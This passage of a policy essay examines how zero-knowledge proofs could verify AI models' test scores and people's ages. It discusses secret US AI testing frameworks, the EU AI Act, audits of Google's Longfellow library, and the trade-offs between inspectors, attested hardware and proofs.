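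Officials need some discretion because a proof can fail for innocent reasons, such as a bug in the developer's software. They may also use it to exempt a military customer, give a favoured company more time or do nothing. If the regulator publishes every result, outsiders can see when it lets a developer off, though they may have no way to make it act.

### Why hidden weights leave fewer ways to disagree

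When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers who think the official test is poor can write a better one and run it themselves without anyone's permission. The regulator's choice of questions is then only one opinion among several.

If the weights are secret, outsiders learn from the proof only that the model scored no more than 300. A researcher who suspects the model can help with chemical weapons has to persuade the regulator to add that subject to the test, or persuade the developer to prove a second score. Customers can still ask the model questions, but filters may block the answers, and the developer can close the account of anyone who probes too much.

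A law could reduce this dependence by letting qualified outsiders set tests and requiring the developer to prove the results. These proofs would take a modest amount of computing for short multiple-choice tests. The law would have to specify who qualifies and how often they may request proofs, since each further proof reveals a little more about the model. For example, an outsider could work out the exact score on a 1,000-question test with ten proofs, by choosing each threshold to halve the remaining range of possible scores.

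### Age checks

Websites that must keep children out raise the same problems, and there the technology is closer to everyday use. A zero-knowledge age check works in four steps:

1. An issuer, such as a government office or a bank, checks a person's documents and signs a digital credential that includes their date of birth.
2. A wallet app on the person's phone stores the credential.
3. A website asks whether the visitor is over 18.
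4. The wallet proves that it holds a credential from an approved issuer with a date of birth at least 18 years ago. The website learns nothing else about the visitor.

In July 2025 Google released the code of Longfellow, a library for such proofs. In *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*, Stapelberg (2025) argued on the company's behalf that people could prove their age without handing over any other data, and that businesses and governments could build on the code for free. He added that the EU's regulation on digital identity encourages member states to include such techniques in the identity wallets they are preparing.

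The privacy argument for zero-knowledge proofs is strong. In the usual credential, the issuer signs a list of hashes and the wallet reveals only the entries a website needs. But the hashes and the signature stay the same each time, so an issuer and a website that compare records can recognise the person. *libZK* (Geoghegan, Frigo and shelat, 2025) quotes a document on the EU wallet that calls zero-knowledge proofs the "only viable mitigation" for this tracking.

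Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, Barnett (2026) objected in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets* that issuers could track every use of a credential and that authoritarian governments could press them to cut a person off. She also noted that the EU's age-checking app had its zero-knowledge features switched on only in a demonstration version. A security researcher had used a browser extension to make the app accept the same "over-18" token repeatedly. Barnett concluded that the proofs "simply push the burden of trust down the road".

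Iain Corby, who directs a trade association for age-check companies, replied that Barnett was blaming the technology for bad ways of using it. He argued that a well-designed system stops the issuer from learning where people present their proofs, and that auditors can check the design against international standards, including new ISO guidance on zero-knowledge proofs and privacy. He is right about tracking, because a wallet can make a proof without contacting the issuer. But people whose app has the feature switched off don't get that protection, so Barnett's warning is still relevant to them.

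Corby's reply does much less to answer her point about exclusion. If every issuer refuses someone, that person can't make a proof, however private such proofs are. Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi, researchers at the browser company Brave, make a similar criticism in *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*, warning that credentials from central authorities create new points of control and risk shutting people out.

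Wallet makers gain power when designers try to stop people from sharing credentials. If nobody can link two proofs of age, one adult's credential can produce a thousand proofs for other people's children without anyone noticing. Designers can prevent this by tying the credential to secure hardware in one phone, but the website then relies on the phone's maker, and people without a suitable phone may be unable to prove their age.

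Websites also rely on the library's programmers. *Google Longfellow* (August 2025), a report by the security firm Trail of Bits, listed 13 issues, two of them serious. One allowed someone to bypass the check on a credential's attributes, such as age. Longfellow's designers later told an IETF meeting that three security reviews had raised no issues with the proof scheme itself. Even if the scheme is sound, a fault in the surrounding code can let a child pass an age check.

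Two developments have made the Longfellow library less dependent on Google. Its designers reported that another organisation, ISRG, had written a compatible version. In September 2026, Google donated Longfellow to a foundation under Linux Foundation Europe. *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation* (Shelat, 2026) described this as "vendor-neutral" stewardship, though Google's staff will continue to develop the code.

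None of this determines who may demand a proof. The EFF pointed out in an earlier article that places without comprehensive privacy laws put few limits on what a verifier can ask. If a wallet confirmed whether its holder was born before any date a website chose, the website could find the exact birth date of anyone born in the past hundred years by asking 16 questions. Easy, private checks may also encourage more websites to ask, so people could end up proving things about themselves far more often.

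### A testing framework the public cannot read

The White House has kept the US government's framework for testing advanced AI models secret, so people can't argue over its contents the way they can read a law that sets the age limit at 18 and argue that it should be 16.

President Trump ordered the framework on 2 June 2026. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that agencies were to create classified benchmarks of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to qualify. Developers could then choose to give federal evaluators access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. The order did not create a licence or give the government a veto.

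On 4 August officials discussed the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would receive the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still confidential in September, and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model.

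Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, sued for the text on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) claims that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products without any oversight. This claim goes further than the order, which left participation voluntary. But a company that had seen the government take Anthropic's models off the market might not feel free to refuse.

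The lawsuit has revealed very little. The first release was 132 pages long, but almost everything of interest was blacked out (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). On 30 October the government withheld another 30 records in full, including a seven-page document dated 31 July titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). News reports up to early December did not indicate that the White House had published the document.

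The White House has argued that national security tests may contain classified information, TechRadar reports. A commentator in Semafor's *View* partly defended the secrecy, arguing that the reviews give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. He conceded that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the large companies that have read the rules can prepare for a review, while open-source developers, whom the government largely left out of the preview, have to guess.

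There are good reasons to hide test questions, especially questions about cyberattacks, which may themselves be dangerous, but those reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework. A regulator could publish the threshold, the definition of a covered model, the exemptions and the verifier, along with a cryptographic commitment to the questions. Developers' proofs would then let outsiders confirm that every company had faced the same hidden test and the same threshold.

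If even the threshold had to stay secret, the regulator could tell it to the developers and publish a commitment to it. A proof could show that a score was below the committed threshold, and anyone could check that two companies' proofs referred to the same commitment. The public would then know that the regulator had held both companies to the same threshold, but not whether the threshold was sensible. The American reviews use federal evaluators, not proofs, so outsiders currently can't check whether companies are held to the same threshold.

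### What AI law accepts as evidence

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, leaves some room for zero-knowledge proofs without naming them as evidence of compliance. The European Commission can itself evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it, including its source code. A developer that follows neither an approved code of practice nor a harmonised European standard must show compliance by other adequate means, and the Commission judges whether they are adequate. For some high-risk systems, an outside assessor can demand the model's parameters only after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. A developer could offer such a proof in either situation, but the Commission or the assessor would decide whether to accept it.

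Technical standards could settle the matter more firmly. Under the Act, a system is presumed to comply if it follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has officially listed. If such a standard accepted proofs, each developer would not have to argue for them, but it is uncertain whether any standard will.

American rules tend to require written disclosure. California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could attach a proof to such a summary, but no official has to check it before the model goes on sale. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026 that would require confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally.

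The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that six technology companies signed in September 2026, relies on auditors hired by the companies themselves. The companies voluntarily promised internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and will aim to have committees of their own boards review compliance by 31 January 2027.

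Support for proofs comes mainly from people who want to verify future agreements. When Anthropic released FlashProve, it suggested using such proofs to check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. It had already committed to building a prototype. *AViD Workshop 2026* gives developers another reason to want one, which is to detect insiders who tamper with a model. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because a law that required proofs would favour companies that can already make them, though publishing the code reduces that advantage.

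Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They and their colleagues recommend faster development of verification technology so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements. They are calling for research and don't ask regulators to accept proofs now. They aren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm, and they oppose any new regulatory apparatus that a few companies could use to concentrate power.

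A pacing rule would also be harder than a test score to turn into something a proof can check. The proposed rule would set thresholds for dangerous levels of automated AI research and encourage companies that crossed one to move resources away from the riskiest work. A proof could show the total computing spent on jobs labelled "risky", but somebody would have to decide which jobs to label that way.

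### An inspector, attested hardware or a proof

The table applies the four questions about trusted parties to the worked rule. It compares an inspector who receives the weights, a test on attested hardware, and a zero-knowledge proof.

| Method | Party | What must it do right? | How many must fail together? | Would anyone notice? | Can anyone replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Inspector | Run the test, report the true score and keep the weights secret | One, unless several inspectors must agree | Only if somebody repeats the test | Yes, but not in time to stop a leak |
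| Attested hardware | Processor maker | Protect its keys and build chips that resist their owner | One, unless several makers' results must agree | Probably not, since a forged report can look genuine | Slowly, because few companies make such chips |
| Attested hardware | Guards | Keep the developer away from the chips | Those at one site | Perhaps, if inspectors check seals | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Designers | Make the proof system sound | One serious error is enough | Not from the proofs, but reviewers might | Yes, by accepting another system |
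| Zero-knowledge proof | Programmers | Include every necessary check | One mistake is enough, unless two independent systems must agree | Not from the proofs, but testers who try to cheat might | Yes, since anyone can write another verifier |
| All three | Rule-maker | Choose a test and threshold that reflect the danger | One agency | Only if outsiders can read the rule | Through elections or the courts |
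| All three | Developer | Serve the tested model and declare any others | One company | Sometimes, from customers, samples or inspections | No, because it is the party under inspection |
| All three | Enforcer | Act when a model fails | One agency | Yes, if the results are public | Through elections or the courts |

The choice of method changes who can falsify or leak the test, but every method still involves a rule-maker, a developer and an enforcer. An inspector who sees a suspicious answer can ask a new question at once, whereas a proof covers only the test specified in its statement. Attested hardware can sign every reply with little overhead, which makes it easier to show that customers receive the tested model.

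A regulator can combine the methods by having an inspector test the model in depth and publish the commitment to its weights. The developer could then prove that sampled replies came from those weights. The public would still depend on the inspector's judgement of how dangerous the model is, but not on the developer's word about which model it serves.

### Many people checking one rule

The best argument for proofs is that they don't depend on a single inspector, who may stop publishing results. The US government's AI testing centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, and Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the administration would alter or mute the centre's findings. If AI developers had published proofs of their test scores, newspapers, rival companies and foreign governments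 could have checked them without the centre's help. Proofs would be especially useful between countries, since neither the United States nor China is likely to trust the other's inspectors.

But any number of people can check a proof without asking whether the rule is a good one. If the regulator set *T* at 900, almost any model could pass, and its developer could truthfully advertise a mathematical proof of compliance. Customers might take this to mean that the model had been proven safe. A minister could also answer critics of the threshold by pointing to the proof, even though it wouldn't address their complaint. Barnett raises a similar worry when she charges that age-check proofs rely on "technical ignorance", though neither she nor her opponents have measured how the word "proof" affects public opinion.

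Publishing the rule in plain language beside each result would make this kind of misuse harder. Readers could easily object to a notice that a model "answered no more than 900 of 1,000 questions about making biological weapons correctly", but would see nothing obvious to object to if told only that it "passed verification". If nobody outside the process can read the framework, the public could get only the second kind of notice.
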